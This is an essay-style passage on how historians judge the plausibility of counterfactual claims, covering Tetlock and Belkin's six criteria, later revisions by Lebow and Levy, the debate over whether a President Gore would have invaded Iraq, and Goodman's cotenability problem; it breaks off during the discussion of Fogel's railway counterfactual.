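# Standards of plausibility for counterfactual history, and whether they carry over to AI scenarios

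## What is counterfactual history, and why does it need standards?

Counterfactual history is the study of what would have happened if some past event had gone differently. The practice is nearly as old as the writing of history. Herodotus held that the Persians would have conquered Greece if they had not lost the sea battle of Salamis in 480 BC, as the political scientist Jack Levy recounts in *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis* (2015). In 2006 the military historian Victor Davis Hanson went further, arguing that a Greek defeat there would have ended Western civilisation early in its development or changed it almost beyond recognition.

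In Hanson's claim, as in every such argument, the supposed change (a Greek defeat) is the antecedent and the outcome (the loss of Western culture) is the consequent. The whole conditional is a counterfactual because its antecedent is known to be false. Logic alone does not lead from a lost battle to a lost civilisation, so the argument also needs connecting principles, which are generalisations or assumptions about how the world works. In *Counterfactuals, Thought Experiments, and Singular Causal Analysis in History*, the philosopher Julian Reiss (2009) found that Hanson's were fairly ordinary. The Persians had suppressed Greek culture in the settlements they held in Asia Minor, and people tend to keep behaving as they have before, so the Persians would have done the same to Athens. The claim also links three conditionals: without the Athenian leader Themistocles the Greeks lose the battle,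 without the battle they lose the war, and without the war they lose their culture. A reader can accept the first and doubt the last, especially since Hanson allows that the Persians left conquered peoples some autonomy in religion and administration.

Nobody can rerun the battle of Salamis with a different result to see what would have followed, so historians need another way to judge which counterfactual claims are more plausible. The psychologist Philip Tetlock and the political scientist Aaron Belkin proposed the best-known standards, a set of six criteria, in 1996. Many historians, though, have thought that no standards could make counterfactual history worthwhile.

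### The sceptics and the reply

E. H. Carr, in his 1961 Cambridge lectures *What Is History?*, called counterfactual history a "parlour game" with no bearing on a historian's work. He observed that a talk on whether the Russian Revolution was inevitable struck nobody as odd, but one on whether the Wars of the Roses were inevitable would sound like a joke. He thought this was because people still minded about 1917. They had suffered from the Bolshevik victory or feared its consequences, so they dwelt on pleasanter outcomes, in which the tsar's minister Stolypin finished his land reform or Kerensky's provisional government held on. Carr granted that historians often discuss the courses open to the people they write about, and he did not object as long as they went on to explain why those people took the one they did.

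The English philosopher Michael Oakeshott raised a deeper objection in a 1933 passage, which the historian Niall Ferguson quotes at length in *Virtual History* (1997). His example was St Paul's escape from Damascus, when friends lowered him from the city walls. If Paul's enemies had caught and killed him then, Christianity might never have become the centre of European civilisation, so one might attribute its spread to his escape. Oakeshott thought that anyone who reasons this way has stopped doing history, and he called sorting events into essential and incidental ones "a monstrous incursion of science into the world of history".

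The diplomatic historian A. J. P. Taylor turned the attitude into a rule: "a historian should never deal in speculations about what did not happen" (quoted in James Fearon's *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science*, 1991). The Counterfactual History Review's *From the Archives* (2015) lists a handful of times Taylor had broken this rule himself, all in the first chapter of a book on German history he published nine years before stating it. Taylor wrote there that if the emperor Joseph II had managed to swap the Austrian Netherlands for Bavaria, most Habsburg subjects would have been Germans, and Prussia would have been lucky to survive even in the north.

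Taylor's lapses suggest the reply to the sceptics, which is that historians who explain single events already make claims about what would have happened otherwise. Other historians had called railways indispensable to American growth. In the 1960s the economic historian Robert Fogel pointed out that "indispensable" is already a claim about an America without railways, and he set out to calculate how that America would have fared with canals and wagons instead.

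Fearon generalized the reply. Suppose someone says that C caused E, where E happened once and cannot be repeated. The analyst can compare this case with similar actual cases, some of which lack C, or imagine this case without C and argue about whether E would still have followed. Fearon holds that these are the only options, because one case gives too few degrees of freedom to support any causal claim. Statisticians count the degrees of freedom in a test as the number of cases, minus the number of explanatory variables, minus one. With one case and one suspected cause, that comes to minus one, so the analyst has to add cases.

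Even statistical studies of hundreds of real cases rely on counterfactuals. To read a regression coefficient as a causal effect, a researcher must assume that the unmeasured causes do not vary systematically with the measured ones. Fearon shows that this assumption is itself a counterfactual claim that the unmeasured causes would not have differed systematically if the cases in the sample had taken other values on the measured ones.

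One of his examples is the "cult of the offensive", the belief among European leaders before 1914 that whoever struck first would gain an enormous advantage. Stephen Van Evera thought this belief was a major cause of the First World War, and he argued for this by imagining the crisis of July 1914 with leaders who understood how strong the defence really was. In his view, they would have felt less pressure to mobilise first, and the quarrel between Austria and Serbia would probably have stayed small. Scott Sagan objected that states with purely defensive plans might have been unable to make credible threats on behalf of their allies, which could have made smaller wars more likely. Because the counterfactual was explicit, the two at least had a specific claim to disagree about.

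The reply works well against Carr. He called the study of history a study of causes, and he defined determinism as the belief that nothing could have happened differently unless something in its causes had been different, which is in effect a counterfactual. Richard Ned Lebow (2000), in *What's So Different about a Counterfactual?*, points out that Carr also relied on a counterfactual when he insisted that Stalin had hijacked the Bolshevik Revolution, since this implies that socialism would have developed differently without Stalin. The reply is much weaker against Oakeshott, who was willing to give up ranking causes as well as counterfactuals. That position is at least consistent, but few historians are willing to adopt it.

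The reply also has a gap when a cause is sufficient but not necessary. If x was necessary for y, then y would not have happened without x. If x was sufficient for y, then x was enough to bring y about, but as Levy points out, this leaves open what would have happened without x, because something else might have been enough too. If the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand at Sarajevo was enough to start a European war in 1914, some other crisis might still have started one had he lived. All that strictly follows is that a world without a war would have been a world without the assassination, which changes the outcome when the historian wanted to change the cause. Levy adds that removing a sufficient cause presumably makes the outcome less likely, since it eliminates one way of reaching it. Lebow writes as though every causal claim implies a counterfactual about the cause, but concedes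 in a footnote that claims about sufficient causes do not.

### Weber's procedure

None of this explains how anyone could know what would have happened. The German sociologist Max Weber had tackled that problem in 1905, in an essay on "objective possibility and adequate causation" in history. (Readers should keep him apart from Steven Weber, a political scientist who wrote in Tetlock and Belkin's 1996 volume.)

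Weber was answering Eduard Meyer, a historian of antiquity. Meyer had traced the Second Punic War to a decision by Hannibal and the war of 1866 to a decision by Bismarck, but he had dismissed the question of whether those wars would have happened anyway as unanswerable and superfluous. Weber replied that the importance of Bismarck's decision depends on the answer to that question. He also noticed that Meyer had himself answered a similar question about the street fighting in Berlin in March 1848. Meyer thought it irrelevant who fired the two shots that set off the fighting, because in that situation any accident would have started it.

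In Weber's procedure, a historian first decides which features of the outcome matter, because she neither can nor wants to explain every detail. For the Athenian victory over Persia at Marathon in 490 BC, the important feature is whether Greek culture would stay free and worldly or become a religious culture under Persian protection. Next she imagines one or a few conditions absent or altered, in this case that the Athenians lost. She then breaks the rest of the situation into components familiar enough for a rule of experience to cover each one, which takes knowledge of both the facts of the case and how people generally behave. For example, the Persians used their subjects' religions as an instrument of rule wherever they could, as they did with the Jews, and Greece had mysteries and oracles they could have used in the same way. Finally she works out what outcome those rules would lead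 her to expect. The condition was causally significant if that outcome differs from the actual one in the features that matter, and insignificant otherwise.

Weber called the result a judgment of objective possibility. It is objective because a historian who says that a priestly Greece was possible after a Persian victory claims to know that conditions able to produce it were present. By contrast, someone who says that a train has "possibly" passed the station means only that they don't know whether it has.

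Such judgments come in degrees, though historians can rarely put numbers on them. Weber, who took much of the theory from the physiologist Johannes von Kries, gave the example of a loaded die, whose off-centre weight favours one face however the player shakes the box. Similarly, a set of conditions is an adequate cause of an outcome when it favours that outcome across the great majority of other imaginable circumstances. Where it does not, Weber spoke of chance causation. If Meyer was right, the general political situation of 1848 was an adequate cause of the Berlin rising and the two shots hardly mattered. If peace would probably have held without the shots, they caused the rising by chance. Weber thought a historian could show at most that a different Greece would have been the adequate effect of a Persian victory at Marathon, not that the victory must have produced one.

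The procedure leaves a good deal to the judgment of the person using it. Reiss remarks that Weber doesn't say exactly how to remove the condition. The Athenians could lose because they blunder, because they never march out, or because twice as many Persians land. Lebow and Levy both credit Weber with the rule of changing as little as possible, but the essay's wording, about modifying one or a few conditions, seems to fit Reiss's reading better. The rules of experience are also rough. Reiss finds historians relying on the rule that people do what they say they will do unless they have a good reason not to, which is compatible with a great many different histories.

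### Different uses, different standards

How much this looseness matters depends on what the counterfactual is for. Often the aim is to understand a single case. Lebow suggests judging how much Mikhail Gorbachev mattered to the end of the Cold War by studying the other men who might have taken over the Soviet Union in 1985, such as Grishin, Romanov and Ligachev. One would infer their policies from their records and the situation they would have faced. Here the antecedent has to be something that could really have happened, because the point is to learn about the actual Soviet Union.

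A counterfactual used to test a theory can describe a world that could never have existed. In international relations, neorealists hold that states with no government above them will inevitably balance against any power that grows too strong. Lars-Erik Cederman reasoned that, if so, a single dominant power should rarely emerge in any world, real or simulated. In his computer simulations such powers emerged regularly, especially when defence had the advantage over attack, the condition that should have favoured the theory most. To challenge this result, a critic would need to show that the simulation left out a condition the theory requires, or that the result does not follow from the conditions it included.

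Other counterfactuals expose double standards. Tetlock and Belkin give the example that if the Bosnians had been blue-nosed dolphins, NATO would not have allowed their slaughter. The remark changes who the victims are but not what happens to them, so that listeners who react differently must ask why. The insinuation is that NATO was slow to act because many of the victims were Muslims. The comparison works even though no sequence of events could have made the victims dolphins.

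Counterfactuals can also reduce hindsight bias. People who know how events turned out tend to overestimate how predictable the outcome was, and a detailed alternative can remind them of the doubt they once felt. The alternative has to be concrete and believable, but it need not be probable. Lebow acknowledges that this uses one bias to counter another, since vivid scenarios seem more likely than they are. A scenario vivid enough to make readers doubt that the outcome was inevitable may therefore be poor evidence that the alternative nearly happened.

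These uses rely on two kinds of counterfactual. In a plausible-world counterfactual, the antecedent could realistically have come about. Lebow's example is the assassination of Franz Ferdinand in Sarajevo. A first attempt had already failed, and Gavrilo Princip got his shot only because the motorcade took a wrong turn and the archduke's car stopped in front of him. If the cars had kept to the planned route, the archduke would have gone home. That makes the antecedent plausible, but Lebow also requires a real probability that the change would produce the consequent, and plenty of near misses would have made no important difference if they had gone the other way.

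A miracle counterfactual has an antecedent that could not realistically have come about, and people use it to explore a theory or a value judgment. John Mueller's Cold War without nuclear weapons is an example, since removing the weapons would require rewriting a century of science and politics. Mueller can still use it to ask whether memories of the Second World War and general satisfaction with the status quo would have kept the superpowers at peace.

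The line between the two kinds is less firm than their names suggest. Lebow classes a Europe dominated by a better-led sixteenth-century Spain as a miracle. Geoffrey Parker suggests that without some unexpected shifts of wind, the Spanish Armada could have given Spain control of England, at least for a time, and Levy accepts this as a small, realistic change. Controlling England would have been a smaller achievement than dominating Europe, but it is hard to say where between the two a counterfactual becomes a miracle.

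### Counterfactuals of convenience

Carr's suspicion about motive still applies. Levy writes of "counterfactuals of convenience", which people construct to support an interpretation or policy they already favour, and the historian Richard Evans finds wishful thinking throughout the genre. The habit is old. Livy argued that Alexander the Great would have lost if he had invaded Italy to fight Rome, and some scholars read the passage as a veiled criticism of the great-man view of history, or even of the emperor Augustus.

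The choice of comparison can decide in advance how a historical event is judged. Lebow argues that the Allied victory of 1918 was a disaster for Polish Jews, because a victorious Germany would almost certainly have had no Hitler and no Holocaust. The victory is usually considered good because it kept Germany from dominating the continent. Lebow also concludes that the First World War would almost certainly not have happened without the assassination of Franz Ferdinand, while the historian Paul Schroeder concludes that too many things would have had to change for peace to last. Levy observes that writers who stress contingency and writers who stress deep structural forces often reach opposite conclusions about the same case. We would expect this pattern if writers chose counterfactuals to fit views they already held.

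Some of these arguments have influenced policy. After the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, former Kennedy officials and many scholars argued that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev would never have sent missiles to Cuba if Kennedy had acted more decisively beforehand. According to Lebow, they had no evidence for this, but it became the conventional wisdom and helped shape later decisions, including the intervention in Vietnam. Evidence that emerged in the Gorbachev years suggested the opposite. Khrushchev had sent the missiles in secret because he overestimated Kennedy's resolve and feared that the American navy would stop any ships that carried them openly.

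## What do Tetlock and Belkin's six criteria ask, and how have others revised them?

Tetlock and Belkin published their criteria in the opening chapter of *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics* (1996), a collection they edited. They wanted a way to tell plausible conjectures from implausible ones that would work for case studies, statistical research and game theory alike. The six criteria are:

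1. Clarity. Specify the antecedent and the consequent, and set limits to both.
2. Logical consistency, or cotenability. State the connecting principles, and make sure they are compatible with the antecedent and with one another.
3. Historical consistency, or the minimal-rewrite rule. Choose an antecedent that changes as few well-established facts as possible.
4. Theoretical consistency. Use connecting principles that agree with the well-established theories relevant to the argument.
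5. Statistical consistency. Use connecting principles that agree with the well-established statistical generalisations relevant to the argument.
6. Projectability. Work out what else the connecting principles predict, and check those predictions against further observations of the real world.

Cotenability excludes self-defeating arguments, such as one that removes the railways from American history but has Americans invent cars early, using technology that would also have given them railways. The minimal-rewrite rule excludes stories like Napoleon with missiles. It also keeps the rest of the past unchanged, which makes it easier to attribute any difference in the outcome to the antecedent. Projectability excludes principles made up for a single case. If someone argues that Hitler would have backed down in 1938 because dictators yield to firm threats, other dictators should have yielded to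 such threats too.

Four of the six criteria concern the connecting principles, where most of the disagreement lies. But an argument can also go wrong earlier, in the statement of what has changed.

### Clarity

"If Franz Ferdinand had survived Sarajevo" could describe at least four different histories, as Levy points out. Princip could have missed, he could have killed only the archduke's wife, Sophie, he could have given up after the first bomb failed, or there could have been no plot at all. Austria-Hungary would presumably have been angrier with Serbia if Sophie had been killed than if the visit had passed without incident. The consequent can be just as vague, since "no war" might mean no Austro-Serbian war or no world war, and it might cover the summer of 1914 or the next several years.

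How the change comes about can also matter. Virmajoki (2020), in *Squeezing Water out of Stones*, a commentary on the six criteria, gives the example of a breakfast without oatmeal. If nobody went shopping, there is probably no bread either, but if the children ate the oatmeal, there is still bread. Virmajoki doesn't find this very worrying, because we can learn what difference the oatmeal makes by imagining it gone and leaving the rest of the kitchen unchanged. Looking for the most likely way it could have gone missing leads to a regress, because we would then need the most likely way for that to have happened, and so on.

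Lebow is stricter and wants the analyst to state the conditions that the antecedent would have required. Some historians have argued that timely public health measures could have greatly reduced deaths from the Black Death. For that to happen, fourteenth-century communities would have had to believe that people could affect the spread of disease, and their rulers would have needed the power to restrict trade and travel over the objections of rich merchants. Europeans did not use large-scale quarantines against plague until the eighteenth century. An analyst can show what quarantines would have done with Virmajoki's approach alone, but needs Lebow's to show that medieval Europe could have used them.

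The economic historian J. D. Gould raised a harder puzzle about clarity. Suppose we want to know what average income in Britain would have been without the Industrial Revolution. Income per head depends on population, because a larger population has to share the same land and capital. But population also depends on income, because better-fed people marry earlier and lose fewer children. It is therefore unclear what population we should assume for the imagined Britain.

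A toy model with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose that technology alone fixes total output, that population is proportional to income per head, and that without the Industrial Revolution total output would be a quarter of its actual level. If we keep the actual population, income per head also falls to a quarter. If we let population adjust, it falls by half, and income per head falls only by half because half as many people share a quarter of the output. The same antecedent therefore implies a loss of either three-quarters or half of income per head, depending on whether we let population adjust.

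Both readings are acceptable. Virmajoki argues that when a cause affects an outcome both directly and through a third factor, we may hold that factor fixed or let it vary, as long as we say which. On the western front, for example, each side answered the other's offensives, so the lines barely moved. We can ask what an extra offensive would have achieved with or without the enemy's response. In Gould's puzzle, we learn more about how Britons would actually have lived by letting population adjust, and we learn how much the existing population owed to industry by keeping it fixed.

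Adding detail does not always help, because each detail makes the story less likely. Lebow illustrates this with the claim that if Mozart had lived to sixty-five, there would have been no world wars and no Holocaust. This would require Mozart to found a new style, other artists to adopt it, the style to hold back romanticism, and the change in art to restrain nationalism. If each step has a 50 per cent chance given the ones before it, five steps have a combined chance of about 3 per cent, and eight have less than half a per cent. Levy therefore recommends moderate detail. Lebow wants analysts to say whether they are predicting one particular world, a set of worlds that share some feature, or merely any world other than ours, which is by far the easiest prediction to defend.

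### Theory and statistics

Historians can use documents to trace how one event led to another, but only up to the point of divergence. After that, they need another way to limit what they may suppose. Edgar Kiser and Margaret Levi warned in the 1996 volume that without a theory the number of possible counterfactuals is practically infinite. For this reason, Levy considers counterfactual analysis even more dependent on theory than ordinary empirical work.

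One example is the claim that there would have been no Cold War if the Soviet Union had been a democracy. It relies on the "democratic peace", the idea that democracies rarely or never fight one another. To meet the theoretical criterion, the analyst needs an accepted explanation of why democracies would keep the peace, such as the restraint that voters place on their leaders. To meet the statistical criterion, she needs evidence that pairs of democracies have fought less often than other pairs of states. She could have either one without the other. According to Virmajoki, Tetlock and Belkin noted that critics had challenged the democratic-peace findings over the choice of cases, the definitions and possible confounding variables.

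A counterfactual argument can rest mostly on good statistics. Lebow describes how the historian Jay Winter estimated the number of British men of each age killed by the First World War. Winter projected pre-war death rates from Prudential life-insurance policies forward to estimate how many men would have died in 1914–18 without a war, then subtracted that from the number who did die. This works because peacetime death rates change slowly and insurers had records of a great many lives. Levy gives the example of American football, where analysts can calculate a team's chance of winning from any point in a game.

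International crises are rarer and less alike, but the psychologist Robyn Dawes argued that a counterfactual inference is justified only if it rests on statistical relationships for which we have reasonable evidence. Levy thinks this goes too far, because security studies has few such relationships. Some of the available figures are also unreliable. Richard Herrmann and Michael Fischerkeller examined American writing on Iran and found that supposed base rates about other countries' motives were often ideological convictions. Lebow and Janice Gross Stein found that ideology had also influenced the data sets scholars used to test deterrence, affecting which episodes counted as cases and which of those counted as Western successes.

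### Would President Gore have invaded Iraq?

The conventional view is that the United States would not have invaded Iraq in 2003 if Al Gore had beaten George W. Bush in the 2000 election. The political scientist Frank Harvey argued in an article, *President Al Gore and the 2003 Iraq War* (2012), and in a book, *Explaining the Iraq War*, that Gore would probably have gone to war as well. The case is a good test of the criteria because both sides have argued it in detail.

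A Gore presidency easily satisfies the minimal-rewrite rule because it required changing only a few disputed ballots in Florida, and Levy uses it as a model of a small change. But both sides start from the same Gore victory, so the rule gives no reason to prefer either side.

Clarity is more useful, because Harvey's argument has several steps. United Nations weapons inspectors had left Iraq in 1998. Harvey thinks that Gore would have wanted them back after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and that he could have got them back with strong powers only by following the same basic strategy as Bush. That strategy then gathered the momentum that led to war. In his *Author's Response to H-Diplo* (2012), a reply to a review by Lebow, Harvey points out that the Clinton–Gore administration had bombed Iraq in 1998, that Gore said in a 2002 speech that the United States could deal with Iraq and Afghanistan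 at the same time, and that critics would have blamed Gore for the inspectors' departure. This is good evidence that Gore would have pressed for inspections, but weaker evidence that he would have invaded. The 1998 bombing could even suggest that he would have settled for air strikes again. Harvey has a strong case if the consequent is "Gore confronts Iraq", but the dispute is over "Gore invades Iraq in 2003".

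Much of the argument between Harvey and Lebow is about cotenability. Harvey cites opinion polls and politicians' statements to show that Gore would have faced the same pressure to act. Lebow objects that the public worried about Iraq largely because the Bush administration kept making unsubstantiated claims about Iraqi weapons and links to al-Qaeda. A Gore presidency would not have run that campaign, so Harvey cannot simply assume that the polls would have been the same. The same problem affects what Democrats said in 2002. They were responding to a president who had already put Iraq at the top of the agenda, so their statements don't show that they would have put it there themselves.

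Harvey replies that the fear of Iraqi weapons was older and more widespread than Lebow allows, since officials and members of Congress from both parties had encouraged it across three administrations. He adds that support for Bush rose sharply when Bush took the matter to Congress and the United Nations, a multilateral approach that Gore favoured and that did not depend on the administration's most exaggerated claims. Lebow also warns that foreign intelligence agencies, whose agreement seemed to confirm the threat, had relied partly on American intelligence. Harvey accepts this but says it would have been equally true under Gore, because much of that intelligence dated from the Clinton years, when the CIA had the same director. This seems a good answer about the intelligence. On public opinion, Harvey shows that Gore would have inherited some of the pressure, but not that it would have been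 as strong without the White House campaign.

Lebow also asks whether Gore would have fought differently in Afghanistan, perhaps catching Osama bin Laden early. Harvey answers that a quick success there would have made Gore more likely to turn to Iraq next. Perhaps it would, but success might also have made the public feel safer, and neither writer has a tested principle for choosing between these effects.

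The theoretical criterion does not settle the matter either. The conventional view relies on theories in which leaders' beliefs shape foreign policy, while Harvey relies on structural pressures that, in the political scientist Elizabeth Saunders's summary of his argument, would have been the same under either president. Both kinds of theory have serious defenders. *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* (2023), a review of twenty years of research, found scholars still divided over whether the Bush administration invaded mainly for security or for American primacy.

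On the statistical criterion, Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken compared assassination attempts that killed a leader with attempts that failed. The successful ones changed the likelihood of war and the failed ones did not, which is strong evidence that individual leaders matter. But this evidence is about leaders on average and does not show what Gore would have done about Iraq. To meet the projectability criterion, Harvey or his opponents would have to show that their principles predict decisions in other crises, but Harvey's reply to Lebow draws almost entirely on American policy towards Iraq.

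So the case depends mainly on cotenability and partly on clarity. Both sides satisfy the minimal-rewrite rule, and the remaining three criteria are too weak, given the available evidence, to favour either. Harvey's work did change the list of possibilities. Elman, Ferguson and Mueller (2017), in *Forum on "Symposium on Counterfactual Analysis"*, summarise his point as a three-way comparison. Most people compare the actual world, in which Bush was president and there was a war, with one in which Gore was president and there was peace. They forget to compare either with a third, in which Gore was president and there was a war anyway.

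Lebow admitted that he had scoffed at the idea until he read the book. In a rejoinder published by H-Diplo/ISSF, he credited Harvey with demolishing the thesis that a small group of neoconservatives caused the war, because opposition to Saddam Hussein extended well beyond them. That conclusion is more secure than the claim that Gore would have invaded, since the neoconservatives could have mattered less than people thought even if Bush was indispensable.

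### Can there be consistency with laws that nobody has?

The theoretical criterion has attracted the most criticism. George Breslauer, who studied Soviet politics, objected in the 1996 volume that fifty years of intensive behavioural research had produced no established laws for a counterfactual to be consistent with. Lebow (2009), in *Counterfactuals, History and Fiction*, adds that the research has not noticeably improved anyone's ability to predict events. He argues that social regularities last only while the culture around them is stable and the people involved have not noticed them. Ferguson wrote in the 2017 forum that the rule should be dropped because he knew of several theoretical generalisations in history but no well-established ones.

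Tetlock and Belkin expected scholars to disagree about which theories were well established, and they found it "disturbing" that each school of thought could produce counterfactuals to support itself. This had happened in Soviet studies during the Cold War, when some scholars thought the Soviet Union was expansionist and others thought it was defensive. Herrmann and Fischerkeller concluded that neither side had stated its theory in a form that evidence could refute.

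Levy concedes that international relations has very few laws, but thinks the criterion can be met without them. A historian explaining one case needs only a principle that holds under the conditions of that case. She can also use different theories for different steps of the argument, if each is well supported in its own field and they do not contradict one another. In the Gore case, for example, she might combine research on how presidents choose advisers with research on how Congress votes when the public feels threatened.

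This approach is reasonable, but it makes the criterion much less demanding. An analyst who can choose a theory for every step can pick the ones that support the conclusion she wants. Lebow asks even less of analysts. He wants them to state the theories, findings and assumptions behind their connecting principles so that readers can judge for themselves. Virmajoki is more relaxed about having many competing theories, and thinks it useful to map the pasts that each would allow. He also points out that if we excluded every theory without adequate support, we would have to give up counterfactual reasoning.

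Lebow has a second objection, which seems to me weaker than the first.

Lebow points out that the most believable antecedents, such as assassinations, illnesses and changes of travel plan, are accidents that no theory of politics could generate. But the criterion applies to the connecting principles, not the antecedent, as his own comparison with epidemiology shows. Epidemiologists studying HIV feed arbitrary infection rates into their models, and the results are informative because they have robust equations for how diseases spread. Political scientists can choose their antecedents just as freely, but they lack such equations.

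### Safe thinking and conflicting criteria

Steven Weber worried that tests of plausibility encourage "the psychologically easy and comfortable task" of imagining changes close to what existing theories cover. People vary the factors they already believe to be important and learn little. He added that if we understood events well enough to know which changes were minimal and what would follow from them, we would no longer need counterfactuals. Lebow quotes him against Fearon's proposal to consider only causes that lie close to their effects, but the complaint applies equally to the minimal-rewrite rule and the theoretical criterion. Elman and colleagues report that the historian Francis Gavin has a related worry. Because accidents and individual leaders are easy to change in a thought experiment, the method may lead scholars to neglect deeper causes that are harder to change.

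The Gore case partly answers Steven Weber. Harvey began with a small and familiar change and reached a conclusion that most of his readers found outlandish. Levy notes that before Harvey, few people had thought that the beliefs of Gore and his likely advisers could help explain Bush's war. The answer is only partial because the identity of the president is exactly the sort of familiar variable Weber had in mind.

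Steven Weber would rather use counterfactuals as "mind-set changers" and "learning devices" than as evidence for explanations. Strict tests of plausibility would hinder the uses he prefers. But anyone who says that Gore would have avoided the Iraq War is making a claim about what caused it, and such a claim needs some test, even if the test discourages bolder ideas.

Tetlock and Belkin admitted that their criteria can conflict. One example is the claim that there would have been no Cold War if the Soviet Union had been democratic. An analyst who cares most about theory has good reason to use this counterfactual, because the democratic peace is among the better-supported generalisations in international relations. But making the Soviet Union democratic by 1945 would require enormous changes to Russian history, and Levy argues that those changes would have had so many other effects that nobody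 could attribute the absence of a Cold War to democracy. Lebow sees this as a general problem, because most theories of international relations concern constitutions, national power and other structures that no small accident could alter.

The usual solution is to choose by purpose, using miracle counterfactuals to test theories and minimal rewrites to explain particular events. This does not help with the question many historians most want to answer, which is whether a deep structure caused a particular event.

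### Two revised lists

Lebow proposed eight criteria of his own in 2000, and Levy proposed another eight in 2015. Both kept the first three of Tetlock and Belkin's 1996 criteria almost intact and changed the last three the most.

| 1996 criterion | Lebow, 2000 | Levy, 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | Keeps it, and asks for the conditions the antecedent would require | Keeps it, and asks whether the link is certain or probable and whether there are several paths |
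| Cotenability | Keeps it | Keeps it |
| Minimal rewrite | Keeps it where possible, but cares more about the kind of change than the number | Keeps it, and prefers antecedents that were likelier beforehand than what happened |
| Theoretical consistency | Weakens it to a duty to state one's theories and assumptions | Keeps it, but accepts generalisations that hold only under certain conditions |
| Statistical consistency | Drops it as a separate test | Makes it part of theoretical consistency, and accepts other kinds of evidence |
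| Projectability | Drops it | Makes it part of theoretical consistency |
| Additions | Enabling counterfactuals must not undercut the antecedent; avoid the conjunction fallacy; recognise that causes are interconnected; consider second-order counterfactuals | Historical accuracy; closeness in time; redirecting counterfactuals; comparison with rival counterfactuals |

Levy merged the statistical criterion and projectability into the theoretical one because he thinks a theory cannot be well established unless it has passed both kinds of test. Lebow dropped them because he doubts that such theories exist. Levy's list therefore allows a critic to reject a connecting principle because it fails in other cases. Under Lebow's, a critic can object if the principle is unstated or contradicts another part of the argument, but has no separate rule for rejecting one that is clear, consistent and false.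 Lebow acknowledges that his criteria cannot validate a counterfactual and can only help to weed out poor ones.

The additions deal mostly with what happens after the antecedent. Lebow's conjunction rule reflects the arithmetic of the Mozart example, and his rule about second-order counterfactuals covers later events that might undo the consequent. Levy's redirecting counterfactuals are the second-order counterfactuals that return history to its original course. Levy's rule of historical accuracy requires everything that follows the antecedent, as well as the antecedent itself, to respect known facts. If Gore had become president, he would still have held the same beliefs, worked with the same intelligence agencies and faced the same Saddam Hussein, and any account of his decisions has to fit those facts.

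Levy took the rule about rival counterfactuals from Harvey, and it may be the most useful addition. The 1996 criteria test one story at a time, and a story in which President Gore avoids war and one in which he goes to war can both pass most of them. When the two are compared directly, each side has to say which facts would favour its own story over the other. The comparison may not settle which story is more plausible, as the dispute over public opinion shows, but it identifies what the two sides would need to find out.

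Lebow replied in 2015 that Levy's list was thoughtful but covered only counterfactuals that test causal claims, which he considers one use among many. Ferguson found most of Levy's rules useful and noticed that the rule about closeness in time would disqualify most of Lebow's 2014 book, *Franz Ferdinand Lives*.

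## When do the steps of a counterfactual argument contradict one another?

Harvey and Lebow disagreed about whether an analyst who imagines Gore as president may assume that the American public would still have feared Iraq. The philosopher Nelson Goodman had shown in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) how hard it is to give a general rule for which facts may be kept in a counterfactual. Tetlock and Belkin took the word "cotenability" from him.

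### Goodman's match

A dry, well-made match sits in a room with plenty of oxygen. Nobody strikes it, but most people would agree that it would have lit if someone had. This claim relies on the law that dry, well-made matches light when struck in enough oxygen, and on the facts that this match was dry and well made and that the room had oxygen. We keep those facts when we imagine someone striking the match, and Goodman asked what entitles us to keep them.

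We can't keep every fact, because one of the facts is that nobody struck the match. It also isn't enough for a fact to be logically compatible with striking it. The match did not light, and that is compatible with striking it, since people often strike damp matches without result. Suppose we keep this fact, along with the good workmanship and the oxygen, and give up the dryness. It then follows from the same law that if someone had struck the match, it would have been damp. Nobody believes this, yet the argument uses only true facts, a true law and valid logic.

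Goodman therefore required more than compatibility. Leaving out some refinements, his proposal has two parts, where A is the antecedent, C is the consequent and S is the set of facts we keep:

- "If A had been true, C would have been true" holds when A and S together lead by law to C, and S is cotenable with A.
- S is cotenable with A when it is not the case that S would have been false if A had been true.

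This gives the right answer about the match. If someone had struck it, it would still have been dry but not still unlit, so we may keep only the dryness. But the second part uses a counterfactual to define cotenability, and the first part was supposed to explain counterfactuals. To show that we may keep the dryness, we must reject the claim that striking the match would have made it damp. To reject that, we must show that we may not keep the fact that the match stayed unlit. To show that, we must already know that the match would have lit if struck, which was the original question. Goodman saw this circle and found no way out of it. Later philosophers tried to avoid it by ranking possible worlds or by imagining interventions from outside.

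Historians can make the same mistake as the person who concludes that the match was damp. Suppose Princip had not fired at Sarajevo. Franz Ferdinand died of a gunshot wound that day, and other conspirators were in the city. If we still assume he died that way, we can conclude that one of them would have shot him. We reject this argument because we already think he would probably have lived.

A less obvious case is Mueller's Cold War without nuclear weapons. Mueller goes through the actual events of the post-war years, including the Cuban missile crisis, and asks whether any major outcome would have been different. Lebow objects that Khrushchev would have had no reason to send missiles with conventional warheads to Cuba, because they could not have deterred an American invasion and might have provoked one. The missile crisis is logically compatible with a world without nuclear weapons, but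 it probably would not have happened in one.

Tetlock and Belkin also call this criterion "logical consistency", which is misleading because logic alone does not rule out either the damp match or Mueller's missile crisis. An analyst has to judge from evidence whether each important fact would have survived the change. The circularity in defining cotenability does not prevent this, because historians can agree on many such judgments without a definition. But it does mean that the criterion cannot settle disputes about what would have survived.

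### Fogel's America without railways

The standard historical example of a contradiction comes from Fogel's work on American railways. Earlier historians had been impressed by how completely the railways took traffic from canals and rivers. In *A Quantitative Approach to the Study of Railroads in American Economic Growth* (1962), Fogel replied that a small advantage would have been enough to take that traffic. He imagined a Chicago merchant who earned nine cents on each bushel of wheat shipped by water. If the railway saved him two cents a bushel, his profit would rise by 22 per cent, which would give him a strong reason to switch. Yet if all the wheat went by rail, the country would save only $3.3 million.

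Fogel therefore calculated what he called the social saving, the difference between what it cost to ship goods in 1890 and what it would have cost to ship the same goods between the same places without railways. The result depends heavily on what replaces the railways. Carrying a ton one mile cost about 25 cents by wagon and less than a cent by train. About 12.7 million tons of corn and wheat travelled from the Midwest to the East and South, and Fogel assumed an average journey of 900 miles. Using wagons would have added $2.86 billion to the cost. With livestock and other omitted charges, he put the total at more than a third of gross national product (GNP), the value of everything the nation produced in a year.

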